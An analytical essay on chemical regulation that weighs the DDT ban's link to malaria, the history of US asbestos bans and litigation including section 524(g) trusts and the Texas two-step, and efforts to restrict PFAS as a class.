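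Many growers switched to mixtures of methyl parathion and toxaphene, which EPA regarded as less acutely poisonous. Toxaphene proved a regrettable substitute because, like DDT, it persists and accumulates in living things. Both chemicals were later on the Stockholm Convention's first list of pollutants to control.

### Did the ban cause malaria deaths?

The 1972 order did not stop any country from spraying houses with DDT, and American companies could still export it, though some defenders of DDT blame the order for tens of millions of malaria deaths. Exports fell by half between 1970 and 1972, before the order took effect. The order may still have made DDT harder to obtain by making production less worthwhile. Only one American company still made DDT by 1971, down from thirteen in the early 1950s, and the order took away its remaining farm customers. EPA's figures end too early to show whether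 this affected malaria programmes.

Malaria had also begun to return before 1972. Sri Lanka, for example, had reduced it to 17 reported cases in 1963 and then stopped routine spraying. In 1969 it had more than half a million cases. Campaigns like this were hard to restart, partly because mosquitoes in many countries had become resistant to DDT.

Easter suggests that the ban may instead have saved millions of lives. He quotes the malaria researcher Robert Desowitz, who blamed farmers, especially cotton growers, for making mosquitoes resistant. This is plausible, because mosquitoes that grow up near sprayed fields are exposed to the same chemical as the crop pests. But an American ban could not stop farmers from spraying cotton in India or Central America. Restrictions on farm use in those places might have slowed resistance, but Easter gives no measurements showing that they did, so his estimate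 of lives saved is as unsupported as the opposing estimate of lives lost.

The critics have a better case against aid agencies. In 1975 EDF sued the US Agency for International Development (USAID) over the pesticides it was supplying abroad. The settlement, USAID's *1975 Court Stipulation* (1975), required the agency to set out which pesticides it would support and on what conditions. This gave officials a reason to be cautious, although it did not ban DDT for malaria control. By the 1990s USAID was paying for little indoor spraying with any insecticide and preferred to fund bed nets. A poor country could therefore be legally allowed to use DDT but unable to afford the spraying.

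WHO had also lost interest in spraying. In September 2006 it announced that it would again promote indoor spraying as a main method of malaria control, including in African regions with constant high transmission, and that DDT was one of the insecticides it recommended. WHO had never withdrawn its approval of DDT for indoor use, although critics took the announcement as an admission that the ban had been a mistake. WHO did acknowledge in the announcement that it had neglected spraying for nearly 30 years.

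South Africa provides the clearest evidence that giving up DDT too early can cause deaths. In 1996 its malaria programme replaced DDT with pyrethroids, a newer group of insecticides. A mosquito species that resisted pyrethroids then returned, and by 2000 the country reported more than 60,000 cases a year, several times the number before the change. Cases fell sharply after the programme brought DDT back. At about the same time, a new malaria drug replaced one that had been failing, so DDT was not responsible for the whole decline.

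The claim that the American order took DDT away from malaria programmes is false, but the complaint about donors and the premature replacement of DDT is sound. Neither is enough to support a figure of tens of millions of deaths. That would require an estimate of how many lives further spraying would have saved, after allowing for resistant mosquitoes, failing drugs and programmes that ran out of money.

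### The Stockholm Convention's exemption

The Stockholm Convention, the treaty on long-lasting pollutants that took effect in 2004, made the same distinction worldwide. It lists most of its chemicals for elimination, but DDT is in Annex B, the list for restriction. A country may make or use DDT only to control disease-carrying insects, and only where it has no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. The country must sign a public register and report how much DDT it uses and under what conditions. The treaty's members regularly review whether any country still needs DDT.

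There is no end date for using DDT against malaria. The European Union sought a timeline at the 2011 meeting of the Stockholm Convention's members, but African countries and India refused, according to Africa Fighting Malaria, a group that supports the use of DDT. The convention's *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT* explains that in 2025 the members concluded that some countries might still need DDT, though "only in very specific settings", and that they will review the question again in 2027.

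Fewer countries now use DDT. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Intersessional Process of consultations with Parties in the DDT register*, the convention's secretariat began discussing phase-out plans with the 18 countries then on the register, and several have since withdrawn from it. An undated UNEP project description lists seven African countries that were still spraying DDT: Botswana, Eswatini, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Some may have stopped since.

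India is the last country known to make DDT in large quantities. The Pioneer's *Beyond DDT* reported in 2025 that India had planned to stop, but extended the phase-out because other countries still wanted to buy DDT. In India, a United Nations project is promoting insecticide-treated nets, bacteria that kill mosquito larvae, and products from the neem tree. None of these can simply replace spraying walls with DDT. Families have to sleep under the nets, for instance, and health workers have to find the water where larvae live.

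Countries that stop using DDT also have to deal with their leftover stocks. BRS Conventions' *Collective Action against DDT*, an account by the treaty's secretariat, lists the safe disposal of old stockpiles among the remaining obstacles, along with a lack of clear scientific guidance on how to stop using DDT.

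## Why did a US asbestos ban take until 2024?

EPA began work on an asbestos ban in 1979, seven years after its order against DDT. It issued the ban in 1989, but a court struck down most of it two years later. EPA issued its next ban in March 2024, after Congress had changed the law. That ban covers only chrysotile (white asbestos), the only type American companies were still importing. By then, annual US use of raw asbestos had fallen by more than 99.9 per cent since the early 1970s.

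### The 1989 ban

EPA issued both bans under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which lets it restrict a chemical already on sale if the chemical presents an "unreasonable risk". According to *Unreasonable Risk*, a legal history of the ban (Rothschild, 2023), EPA chose asbestos as its test case for that power. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, including studies of insulation workers, and the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure.

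The 1989 rule would have ended the manufacture and import of nearly all asbestos products in three stages, starting with flooring, roofing felt and clothing in August 1990, then most brakes in 1993, and finally pipes, shingles and coatings in 1996. EPA could grant a waiver if no substitute appeared in time. It expected the rule to save 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The estimate fell to 148 lives if EPA discounted the benefits, giving less weight to lives saved later.

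Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out most of the rule. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (Smith, 1991), the court accepted that asbestos was dangerous but found that EPA had not justified banning it.

### The "least burdensome" requirement

The act required EPA to protect people "using the least burdensome requirements". It listed the agency's options, from a complete ban down to milder measures such as warning labels and record-keeping. Smith read the list as requiring EPA to start with the mildest option, work out the costs and benefits of each in turn, and show that nothing short of a ban would reduce the risk enough.

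EPA had compared only two situations, one with no further regulation under the act and one with no asbestos manufacture. The five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates. The agency argued that no exposure was free of risk, and that workplace regulators could not protect everyone who installed or repaired asbestos products or was near them as they wore out. Smith agreed that EPA could use the act to deal with all these exposures together, but he wrote that Congress had not asked for zero risk and that EPA had never calculated how many deaths milder rules would prevent. The manufacturers claimed that stricter controls could cut workers' exposure from brakes by as much as 90 per cent.

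The act's wording supports Smith on the need to compare alternatives, but his method was very demanding. EPA was considering 39 products and would have had to assess several options for each. Rothschild reports that the agency did not try to ban another chemical under this part of the act before Congress amended it.

### What each life would have cost

Smith went through EPA's own estimates product by product:

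| Product banned | Lives saved | Cost (million dollars) | Cost per life saved (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |

The fractions are statistical averages. A ban that saves 0.32 lives would prevent about one death if governments adopted it three times over.

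The table omits brakes and similar products because Smith gave no cost for them, although they accounted for more than 102 of the lives saved. Banning the five products above would have cost $408 million to $710 million, which leaves $42 million to $90 million of EPA's total for brakes and everything else. By this rough estimate, each life saved by banning asbestos brakes would have cost less than $1 million.

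The whole ban therefore cost much less per life saved than the figures for pipe and shingles suggest. EPA's totals work out to between $2 million and $5 million per life saved. Reason's *The Price of Life* cites a much higher estimate of $49 million and contrasts it with research finding that workers in dangerous jobs demand about $5 million in extra wages for each statistical death. But $49 million cannot be the average under EPA's figures and is closer to the cost per life saved of banning pipe. Smith still had good reason to look at each product separately, because the large benefit from banning asbestos brakes did not justify a ban on shingles.

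Smith also objected to how EPA had counted the ban's benefits. The agency had estimated them only up to the year 2000 and treated later benefits as an unquantified extra. *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, a study of EPA's decisions, describes the estimates as covering 13 years of exposure. A 20-year-old starting work at the time could have been exposed for another 30 years after that. Smith wrote that EPA could not leave out so much and then use the unquantified benefits as a "trump card" to justify any cost.

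Counting a longer period would have helped EPA's case, but another of Smith's corrections would have hurt it. EPA had discounted each death from the date of exposure, and Smith thought it should discount from the date of injury. At the 3 per cent rate EPA used in some of its estimates, a death prevented 30 years from now counts as 0.41 of a death prevented today (1 ÷ 1.03³⁰).

Rothschild argues from EPA's archives that the agency could have justified the ban by quantifying all the benefits it knew about. This is plausible for gaskets and brakes but less so for shingles, where the benefits would have had to be at least 14 times larger to bring the cost down to $5 million per life saved. Quantifying the benefits also would not have supplied the missing comparison with milder rules.

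After its hearings closed, EPA had also adopted some important exposure estimates based on data from similar jobs. These estimates raised the expected benefits by more than a third, and the companies had no chance to question them.

### Could the substitutes be worse?

EPA refused to weigh the dangers of the products that would replace asbestos. It argued that a regulator should not delay action on a known, serious hazard until someone had measured the risk of every alternative. Smith answered that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or its replacement caused it.

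The evidence on brakes partly supported Smith. Most new cars already had asbestos-free disc brakes, and he suggested that he might have upheld a ban there if EPA had considered milder options. But the brakes on older cars had been designed around asbestos, and in a study commissioned by EPA, mechanical engineers warned that replacement parts without it might not be safe. EPA left the issue to the government's road-safety regulator, which had not yet set standards for such parts.

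For water pipes, the likely substitutes were ductile iron and PVC, a plastic made from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. EPA conceded that making PVC pipe might be as risky for an individual worker as making asbestos pipe. Smith cited another EPA estimate, that PVC plants might cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year, while the pipe ban would save only a fraction of a life annually. This comparison was unfair to EPA because PVC plants supply many products besides pipe, and only the extra PVC needed to replace asbestos pipe should count. Under the same estimate, strict controls could reduce the 20 deaths to one.

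Smith required EPA to respond once someone produced credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, but not to test every substitute. This requirement is a reasonable protection against regrettable substitution. However, it also gives manufacturers a way to slow a ban, because they usually know more about the alternatives than the regulator.

A few parts of the 1989 rule survived. Flooring felt and several kinds of asbestos paper remained banned, as did any use that began after August 1989. Asbestos brakes, pipe and roofing stayed legal.

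### What Congress changed in 2016

By the 2010s, states had passed more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards, and manufacturers wanted uniform federal rules. Democrats wanted a stronger EPA. In the 2016 amendments, Republicans accepted new powers for the agency, and Democrats accepted wider limits on what states could do.

Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement. EPA now has to evaluate chemicals already on the market and decide, without considering cost, whether each presents an unreasonable risk. If one does, the agency must restrict it enough that the risk is no longer unreasonable. When choosing between possible restrictions, EPA must consider cost and whether substitutes will be available. A phase-out has to begin within five years, though it can take longer to finish. EPA may grant temporary exemptions for critical uses.

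Rothschild thinks the Democrats made a bad bargain because, in her view, the requirement to weigh costs was not what defeated the 1989 ban. The figures for the next ban, however, suggest that the change mattered a lot.

### The 2024 rule, use by use

EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) set a separate deadline for each remaining use:

| Use | Last date |
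|---|---|
| Replacement car brakes, other vehicle brakes and clutches, oilfield brake blocks, exhaust and other gaskets | November 2024 |
| Sheet gaskets in most chemical plants | May 2026 |
| Sheet gaskets for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment | May 2029 |
| Sheet gaskets for processing nuclear material | May 2029, or December 2037 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina |
| Diaphragms in chlorine plants | May 2029, with extensions to 2032 and 2036 |

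The rule lets car brakes already fitted by the deadline stay in use until they wear out. It doesn't cover the brakes on NASA's Super Guppy, a single cargo plane for oversized equipment, because EPA found no unreasonable risk from their use. EPA left asbestos in old buildings to a separate evaluation.

Chlorine plants were the only American businesses still making anything from raw asbestos. These plants pass electricity through salt water to produce chlorine, hydrogen and caustic soda. Some used an asbestos diaphragm in each cell to keep the products apart, because chlorine and hydrogen can ignite if they mix. Three companies owned the eight plants that still used asbestos, which had about a third of the country's chlorine capacity.

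EPA had proposed a two-year deadline, but water suppliers and the industry warned that it could cause a shortage of chlorine for disinfecting drinking water. The final rule banned imports of asbestos for diaphragms immediately, which was easy because the companies had already stopped importing it and had enough in stock. Chlorine plants got at least five years to convert. They can switch to asbestos-free diaphragms, which is fairly simple, or install membrane cells, which use less energy but need new piping, storage tanks and power supplies.

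OxyChem planned to convert three plants to membranes one after another. EPA therefore allowed a company doing this to keep using asbestos at two plants until 2032 and at one until 2036, provided it finished the earlier conversions on time. EPA refused Olin's request for seven years to fit new diaphragms at two plants because Olin had not shown why five were too few. In the meantime, workers' average exposure over a shift must stay below 0.005 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, a fortieth of the workplace limit in force in 1991.

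Converting all eight plants would cost $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion. EPA expected most of this conversion to happen eventually without the rule, so it put the rule's net cost to chlorine producers at no more than $7 million a year, at a 3 per cent discount rate. It valued preventing the cancers it could count at only about $6,000 a year. EPA also expected cleaner air from lower electricity use, possibly worth millions of dollars a year, and could not estimate the benefits for several smaller uses. Even so, Smith would hardly have accepted these figures in 1991. Under the amended act, EPA could find the risk unreasonable because some workers faced more than one extra case of cancer per 10,000 people, however few those workers were.

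### How the ban survived

Industry groups said the 2024 rule went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups said it did not go far enough. Their lawsuits were consolidated in the Fifth Circuit. In June 2025, under a new administration, EPA told the court that it intended to reconsider the ban, but it dropped that plan in July.

On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every petition because no petitioner had shown standing, the right to bring a case. To have standing, a petitioner must show an actual or imminent injury that the rule caused and that the court could remedy. The government had not raised the issue, but the judges raised it themselves a few days before the hearing (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*).

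The chemical industry associations had spent only a sentence or so on standing and had not shown which companies were their members when they filed. Olin, which the rule regulated directly, could probably have shown an injury, but it had withdrawn in May 2026. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, a post by a workers' compensation lawyer (Gelman, 2026), reports that the union described thousands of workers exposed to gaskets but named none of them. A firefighters' union cited figures showing that firefighters have twice the usual rate of mesothelioma, but the court found its claim of increased risk too speculative.

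The ban therefore remains in force, but the court did not rule on whether EPA had justified it. A decision two months earlier suggests the ban might not have survived such a review. On 15 September 2026, a different panel of the same court struck down EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. That rule had banned 40 of 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The court found legal errors and too little evidence, and cancelled the finding of unreasonable risk on which the rule depended (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*).

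The challenge to the methylene chloride rule was the first to a rule of the kind Congress required in 2016, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025). Engelhardt called the rule "similar" to the asbestos one but declined to discuss what the decision meant for later cases. EPA may also attempt less in future, because in April 2026 it was finalising procedures that would let it leave some uses of a chemical out of its risk evaluations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026).

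### Bans elsewhere and the Rotterdam Convention

Rothschild counts 70 countries that banned asbestos before the United States did. France banned it in 1997, and Canada, then a major exporter, challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization, arguing that France could have controlled the use of chrysotile instead. The organization's appeal body rejected this argument in 2001 because France was entitled to try to stop the spread of the risk altogether, and controlled use would not achieve that. EPA had made much the same case for a US ban to the Fifth Circuit ten years earlier and lost.

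The European Union and Canada also gave chlorine plants extra time. The EU banned most remaining uses of chrysotile from 2005 but let a few plants keep using asbestos diaphragms until 2025. Canada closed its last asbestos mines in 2011 and banned asbestos in 2018, with an exemption for chlorine production until the end of 2029.

The world still produces more than a million tonnes of asbestos a year. Russia is the largest producer, followed by countries including Kazakhstan, China and Brazil. India is the largest importer and uses most of its asbestos in cheap cement roofing. Brazil supplied the 152 tonnes that American chlorine producers imported in 2022. EPA notes that Brazil's Supreme Court banned mining and export that year, but a mine in the state of Goiás continued to export under a state law.

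Listing chrysotile under the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, would require exporters to respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept shipments, but it would not ban the material. The treaty already lists the five other types of asbestos, and its scientific committee has recommended adding chrysotile. But a listing needs the consent of every member present, and at least one exporting or importing country has objected at each meeting that has considered it, from 2006 to 2025. Canada was among the objectors until 2011. Prominent opponents since then have included Russia, Kazakhstan and Zimbabwe, which maintain that chrysotile can be used safely, although the World Health Organization says that all types of asbestos cause cancer.

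In 2023 a group of countries proposed letting a three-quarters majority of the Rotterdam Convention's members list chemicals that a few governments were blocking. The Montreal Protocol has a voting rule for its adjustments, but the Rotterdam proposal failed.

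## Can lawsuits and bankruptcy remove a product without a ban?

American asbestos use had already fallen by 96 per cent from its peak when the Fifth Circuit threw out most of EPA's ban in 1991. The economist Michelle White argues in *Asbestos and the Future of Mass Torts* that liability, not regulation, was the main cause of the decline. By the start of 2001, 600,000 people had sued more than 6,000 companies for damages.

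### *Borel* and the duty to warn

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He testified that he had known the dust was bad for him, but that he and his colleagues thought it dissolved in the lungs. *Courts as Policymakers*, a study of asbestos litigation, explains that workers' compensation laws generally prevented employees from suing their employers. Borel therefore sued eleven manufacturers of the insulation he had used. He died of mesothelioma before the trial, and his widow took over the case.

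She won, and in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973) the Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict. The court accepted that asbestos insulation might be useful enough to justify the risk, but held that it was "unreasonably dangerous" without an adequate warning, because workers had a right to decide whether to take that risk. Manufacturers had to warn only of dangers they could reasonably foresee, but the court held them to the knowledge of an expert, which meant following the medical research and testing their own products. During Borel's career, none of the manufacturers had warned insulation workers or tested how the products affected those workers.

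Borel had used many companies' products, and no doctor could say which exposure had made him ill. The trial court held the six remaining defendants jointly and severally liable, so his widow could collect the whole sum from any one of them. The jury set the damages at $79,436, of which four other companies had already paid $20,902 in settlements.

The ruling did not require companies to stop selling asbestos, since they could meet their duty with a clear warning. But a new label could not protect them from claims over decades of unlabelled sales.

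### From one verdict to Johns-Manville's bankruptcy

Gelman describes *Borel* as the case that opened the modern era of asbestos litigation. Later plaintiffs still had to prove much of the same case. In 1981 a Texas trial court treated issues from *Borel* as settled, but the Fifth Circuit reversed its order the following year in *Hardy v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation*.

Borel's lawyers had relied heavily on published research, which showed what manufacturers should have known, and the jury did not find any of the manufacturers grossly negligent. Later plaintiffs had stronger cases because they obtained internal company records showing that the industry had suppressed information about the health risks for decades. A company could no longer defend itself just by arguing that the science had been unclear, and a jury that believed the company had hidden a known danger might add punitive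 damages.

Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company and one of the *Borel* defendants, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It was still solvent but faced thousands of lawsuits and expected many more from people who were not yet ill. Its own employees were generally limited to workers' compensation. But other companies' workers could sue it as a supplier for medical costs, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, according to Regulation's *Manville and Product Liability* (1982).

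### How a section 524(g) trust pays claims

Ordinary bankruptcy deals poorly with creditors who do not yet know that they have a claim. The courts approved a trust to pay Johns-Manville's present and future claimants, and in 1994 Congress wrote a similar arrangement into section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code. It works in five steps:

1. The company files under Chapter 11, which lets it keep operating while it reorganises its debts. The filing automatically halts most lawsuits against it.
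2. The company negotiates a plan with its claimants and with a representative whom the court appoints for people who will fall ill later. At least 75 per cent of the current claimants who vote must approve the plan.
3. The company funds a trust with some mixture of cash, shares, promises of future payments and rights under its insurance policies.
4. The court issues a channelling injunction, which directs present and future asbestos claims to the trust and protects the reorganised company from lawsuits over them.
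5. The trust values each claim, usually according to the disease, and pays a fixed share of that value called the payment percentage.

The payment percentage is meant to leave enough money for people who claim later. Suppose a trust has $200 million and expects valid claims worth $2 billion. It can pay 10 per cent, so a person with a claim valued at $100,000 receives $10,000. If the trustees later find that the remaining claims will be twice as large as they forecast, they must cut the percentage to 5 per cent. The next person with the same illness then gets $5,000.

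Bankruptcy plans differ widely in how they raise money for claimants. Kaiser Gypsum and a related company faced more than 38,000 asbestos lawsuits, according to *The Fourth Circuit's 2025 Bankruptcy Decisions*, by the law firm Ward and Smith. Their parent contributed $49 million, and the two companies added a $1 million note. The main source of money, however, was an insurance policy that covered up to $500,000 per claim with no limit on the total. People with insured claims could still go to court. The insurer would pay any award up to the policy limit, and the trust would pay the deductible. Only uninsured claims went directly to the trust. Every claimant who voted supported the plan, and the appeals court approved it over the insurer's objections.

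### How much of the decline did lawsuits cause?

The US Geological Survey (USGS) has estimated American asbestos use for every year since 1900. The figures below come from its *Asbestos Statistics* (2008), except the last, which is from its 2026 summary.

| Year | Tonnes used | Share of peak | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 803,000 | 100% | *Borel* decision; first US ban on some asbestos products |
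| 1975 | 551,000 | 69% | Recession |
| 1976 | 659,000 | 82% | |
| 1979 | 561,000 | 70% | |
| 1980 | 359,000 | 45% | Recession |
| 1982 | 247,000 | 31% | Johns-Manville's bankruptcy |
| 1987 | 84,300 | 10% | |
| 1989 | 55,300 | 7% | EPA's ban on nearly all asbestos products |
| 2000 | 14,600 | 2% | |
| 2025 | 50 | 0.006% | |

Lawsuits explain little of the first big drop in asbestos use. Use fell by 28 per cent in 1975 and then rose by 20 per cent in 1976, although the legal threat remained. An economic slump fits that pattern better.

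Construction also explains much of the drop in 1980. Flooring, cement pipe and roofing accounted for 143,000 tonnes of that year's 202,000-tonne fall in asbestos use, while the amount used in brakes and clutches rose slightly (Matos and Virta, 2005, *Asbestos End-Use Statistics*). Asbestos also cost 71 per cent more in 1980 than in 1973, after adjusting for inflation.

Neither cause can explain the decline that followed. Between 1980 and 1987, asbestos use dropped by more than three quarters, even though its real price fell by about a third and American building recovered from 1983. This is the strongest evidence for White's argument. The decline between 1980 and 1989 made up 38 per cent of the total fall in use since 1973.

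Manufacturers in the 1980s faced other pressures besides liability. The federal government had begun limiting workers' exposure in the 1970s, which made asbestos more expensive to handle safely, and customers had become afraid of it. Matos and Virta attribute the downturn after 1976 to regulation and health concerns, and say that liability and public opposition encouraged companies to look for alternatives. The effect of each cause is hard to measure separately because the medical research that helped plaintiffs win also supported stricter rules and alarmed buyers.

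Lawsuits probably helped push American companies to replace asbestos, although comparing American use with world use cannot separate their effect from that of regulation and public opinion. American use in 2003 was about 1 per cent of its 1980 level, while Virta's *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003* puts world use at 45 per cent of its 1980 level. EARTH Magazine's *Mineral Resource of the Month* credits the whole decline to substitutes such as mineral wool insulation. Companies needed substitutes, but safer materials for many uses had been known since the 1930s, four decades before asbestos use peaked. Manufacturers abroad could have switched too, yet world production was slightly higher in 1989 than in 1973.

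The effect of liability depended heavily on whether manufacturers had a good replacement for asbestos. In 1984 they were still putting 48,000 tonnes a year into brakes and clutches, as much as in 1979. Chlorine producers kept using asbestos in their diaphragms for decades after most other industries had stopped, and they had no final deadline until EPA's 2024 rule.

### Why liability works slowly

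Asbestosis usually appears 10 to 25 years or more after a worker's first exposure, according to the medical evidence in *Borel*. A manager deciding whether to sell a dangerous product may have retired by then. Even one who plans that far ahead will probably discount the future cost. At 10 per cent a year, a $100,000 claim due in 30 years is worth about $5,700 today (100,000 ÷ 1.10³⁰), which a profitable product can easily cover.

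Econlib (2004), an economics website, quotes White herself as writing that neither liability nor regulation works well when harm takes decades to appear, because managers "tend to heavily discount the future". This is consistent with her view that liability ended asbestos use, because it did so only after several generations of workers had breathed the dust.

A plaintiff also has to show whose product caused the harm. This was a serious obstacle in suits against Johns-Manville because many companies sold asbestos. Joint liability, as in *Borel*, makes it easier for a plaintiff to collect, but a company that supplied a small part of the asbestos may have to pay the shares of companies that have gone bankrupt. Its costs then depend on which other companies are still solvent as well as on how much harm it did.

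Some companies cannot pay. By the time White wrote her study, 85 had filed for bankruptcy because of asbestos claims, and several insurers had failed or were in financial trouble. Companies and insurers had spent more than $54 billion on the litigation. NBER's *Asbestos and the Future of Mass Litigation*, a summary of White's research, gives estimates of $200 billion to $265 billion for the eventual cost and 1.1 million to 3 million for the eventual number of claimants.

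Most of that money arrives long after the exposure it is meant to compensate. In the early 2000s, about 30 years after American asbestos use peaked, the American Academy of Actuaries reported that the number of new claims each year was still rising. Many people had expected it to decline by the end of the twentieth century.

### The Texas two-step

A company can also try to limit its liability by reorganising before it files for bankruptcy. Texas law allows a company to split in two and divide its assets and debts between the new companies. In 2017 Georgia-Pacific, which makes building materials and paper, used this law in a manoeuvre lawyers call the Texas two-step. It put its asbestos liabilities into a company called Bestwall and kept most of its operating assets separate. Bestwall then filed for bankruptcy, which halted the lawsuits.

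Defenders of the two-step bankruptcy say that a single proceeding can settle every claim, and Georgia-Pacific agreed to pay for both the bankruptcy and any resulting trust. Claimants object that a healthy company gets the protection of bankruptcy without the usual scrutiny and risk. Delay also pressures them to settle, because mesothelioma often kills within two years of diagnosis. Bloomberg Law's *'Two-Step' Spat Returns as Claimants, Senators Appeal to Justices* (2026) found no resolution in sight after eight years.

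American appeals courts disagree about whether a solvent company can use bankruptcy in this way. In 2023 the Third Circuit rejected the bankruptcy filing of LTL, a company Johnson & Johnson had created to handle claims over its talc products. The court reasoned that LTL was not in financial distress and so had no valid reason to file, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn.

The Fourth Circuit, which covers North Carolina, has been more receptive. In August 2025 it ruled that federal courts can hear a solvent company's bankruptcy case, and its judges later voted eight to six against reconsidering the ruling. Judge Robert King, who dissented, called Bestwall's case a "manufactured sham bankruptcy". In February 2026 another panel decided that a two-step filing by a solvent company is not automatically in bad faith, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (2026).

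On 1 June 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the Bestwall claimants' appeal (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Passes on Georgia-Pacific Unit 'Two-Step' Bankruptcy*, 2026). That left the Fourth Circuit's decision in place without settling the disagreement between the courts. In August, a bankruptcy judge refused to put an independent trustee in charge of the case, though claimants had hoped a trustee would speed up a settlement (Weston, *North Carolina corporate legal battle takes significant turn for families*, 2026). By November, critics of the two-step were again asking the Supreme Court to intervene (Law360, *4th Circ. 'Haven' Sets Up High Court Test On Texas Two-Step*).

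### Can liability deter before anyone wins a case?

Liability may achieve more than court awards show, because companies can also respond to lawsuits they expect. An insurer that thinks a product will produce claims in 30 years can charge a higher premium now or refuse to cover it. A lender worried about bankruptcy can raise its interest rate. Today's managers then face a cost that would otherwise come much later, which partly answers White's concern about discounting. After Johns-Manville went bankrupt, insurers and lenders had good reason to look closely at other asbestos companies, and those companies could avoid adding to their future claims by switching to a substitute.

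But the insurers that failed or ran into trouble had evidently charged too little for asbestos risks. They couldn't price the hazard without understanding it, and the industry had suppressed much of the evidence. So expected liability could have hastened the decline of asbestos in the 1980s but done little to discourage its use in the 1940s. The two-step could also weaken the pressure from expected liability, if lenders come to believe that a solvent company can move its liabilities into a subsidiary and keep its main business out of bankruptcy.

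## Can thousands of PFAS be phased out as one class?

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) number in the thousands, and chemists can keep designing more, whereas asbestos is a name for six minerals and the first version of the Montreal Protocol controlled eight chemicals. Companies have largely stopped using the two best-known PFAS, PFOS and PFOA, but often replaced them with closely related ones. The European Union is now considering a ban on almost the whole class, with exemptions for uses that are hard to replace.

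### Why PFAS last, and how many there are

All PFAS contain bonds between carbon and fluorine, which the European Commission's *PFAS pollution* ranks among the strongest in organic chemistry. Breaking one takes nearly a fifth more energy than breaking the carbon–hydrogen bonds in ordinary oils and fats. Fluorine atoms also pack closely around a chain of carbon atoms and shield it from chemical attack. PFOA, which manufacturers used in making non-stick coatings, has eight carbons, seven of them in a fluorinated tail:

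CF₃–(CF₂)₆–COOH

The tail repels water and grease, while the acid group at the other end dissolves in water. Bacteria can break down the unfluorinated parts of some larger PFAS, but this usually leaves another long-lasting PFAS.

Because of this persistence, cutting emissions does not reduce the amount already in the environment. CFC-11 slowly disappears from the atmosphere once emissions stop. But if a factory releases 100 tonnes a year of a chemical that never breaks down, 3,000 tonnes will have built up after 30 years, and halving the releases then will only slow the increase.

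The usual definition of PFAS comes from the OECD, and White & Case's *Europe's PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026) quotes it in full. In short, a PFAS is any substance with at least one CF₃ or CF₂ group whose carbon has no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine attached. Teflon and the antidepressant fluoxetine both qualify, as does the refrigerant HFC-134a (CF₃–CH₂F), because of its CF₃ group. HFC-32 (CH₂F₂) does not, because its only carbon has hydrogen attached.

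Counts of PFAS vary because the class is defined by chemical structure rather than by a fixed list. White & Case put the number covered by the EU proposal at more than 10,000, and CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* puts it at around 14,000. The European Court of Auditors' critical review, *The EU approach to PFAS* (November 2026), estimates that about 10,000 PFAS exist but that companies make and use only some 1,400 of them.

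### From PFOA to GenX

In 2009 DuPont introduced a replacement for PFOA under the trade name GenX. Its main ingredient is a smaller acid with an oxygen atom in the chain:

CF₃–CF₂–CF₂–O–CF(CF₃)–COOH

People excrete GenX much faster than PFOA, which stays in the body for years. But GenX is very persistent and travels easily in water. In 2017, residents of Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that their drinking water contained GenX from a chemical plant upstream. In 2024, EPA set drinking-water limits of 4 parts per trillion for PFOA and 10 parts per trillion for GenX, though it later moved to withdraw the GenX limit.

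Makers of stain-proof fabrics similarly switched from chemicals with eight fluorinated carbons to ones with six or four. The shorter molecules generally leave the body sooner, but they last as long in the environment and are harder to filter out of water. In 2024 the EU also restricted a group of six-carbon chemicals.

The European Court of Auditors found that restricting a single PFAS in the EU takes five years on average and often leads companies to switch to another PFAS. Even if officials restricted 20 at a time, restricting all 1,400 in use would take 350 years (1,400 ÷ 20 × 5).

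Regulators can move faster by restricting a family of similar chemicals together. A 2026 regulation added a family of acids with 9 to 21 carbons to the EU's list of persistent organic pollutants, according to *PFAS* (2026), an article by the French campaign group Générations Futures. The listing covers 13 chain lengths at once, but companies can still switch to a PFAS outside the family.

### When the manufacturers left

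The first large withdrawal began in May 2000, when the American manufacturer 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, which it used in Scotchgard fabric protector and firefighting foam. The company had found PFOS in blood-bank samples from across the United States, and EPA was concerned that the chemical lasted a long time and built up in people. 3M had largely completed the phase-out by the end of 2002. US government surveys show that average PFOS levels in American blood fell by more than 85 per cent between 1999–2000 and 2017–2018.

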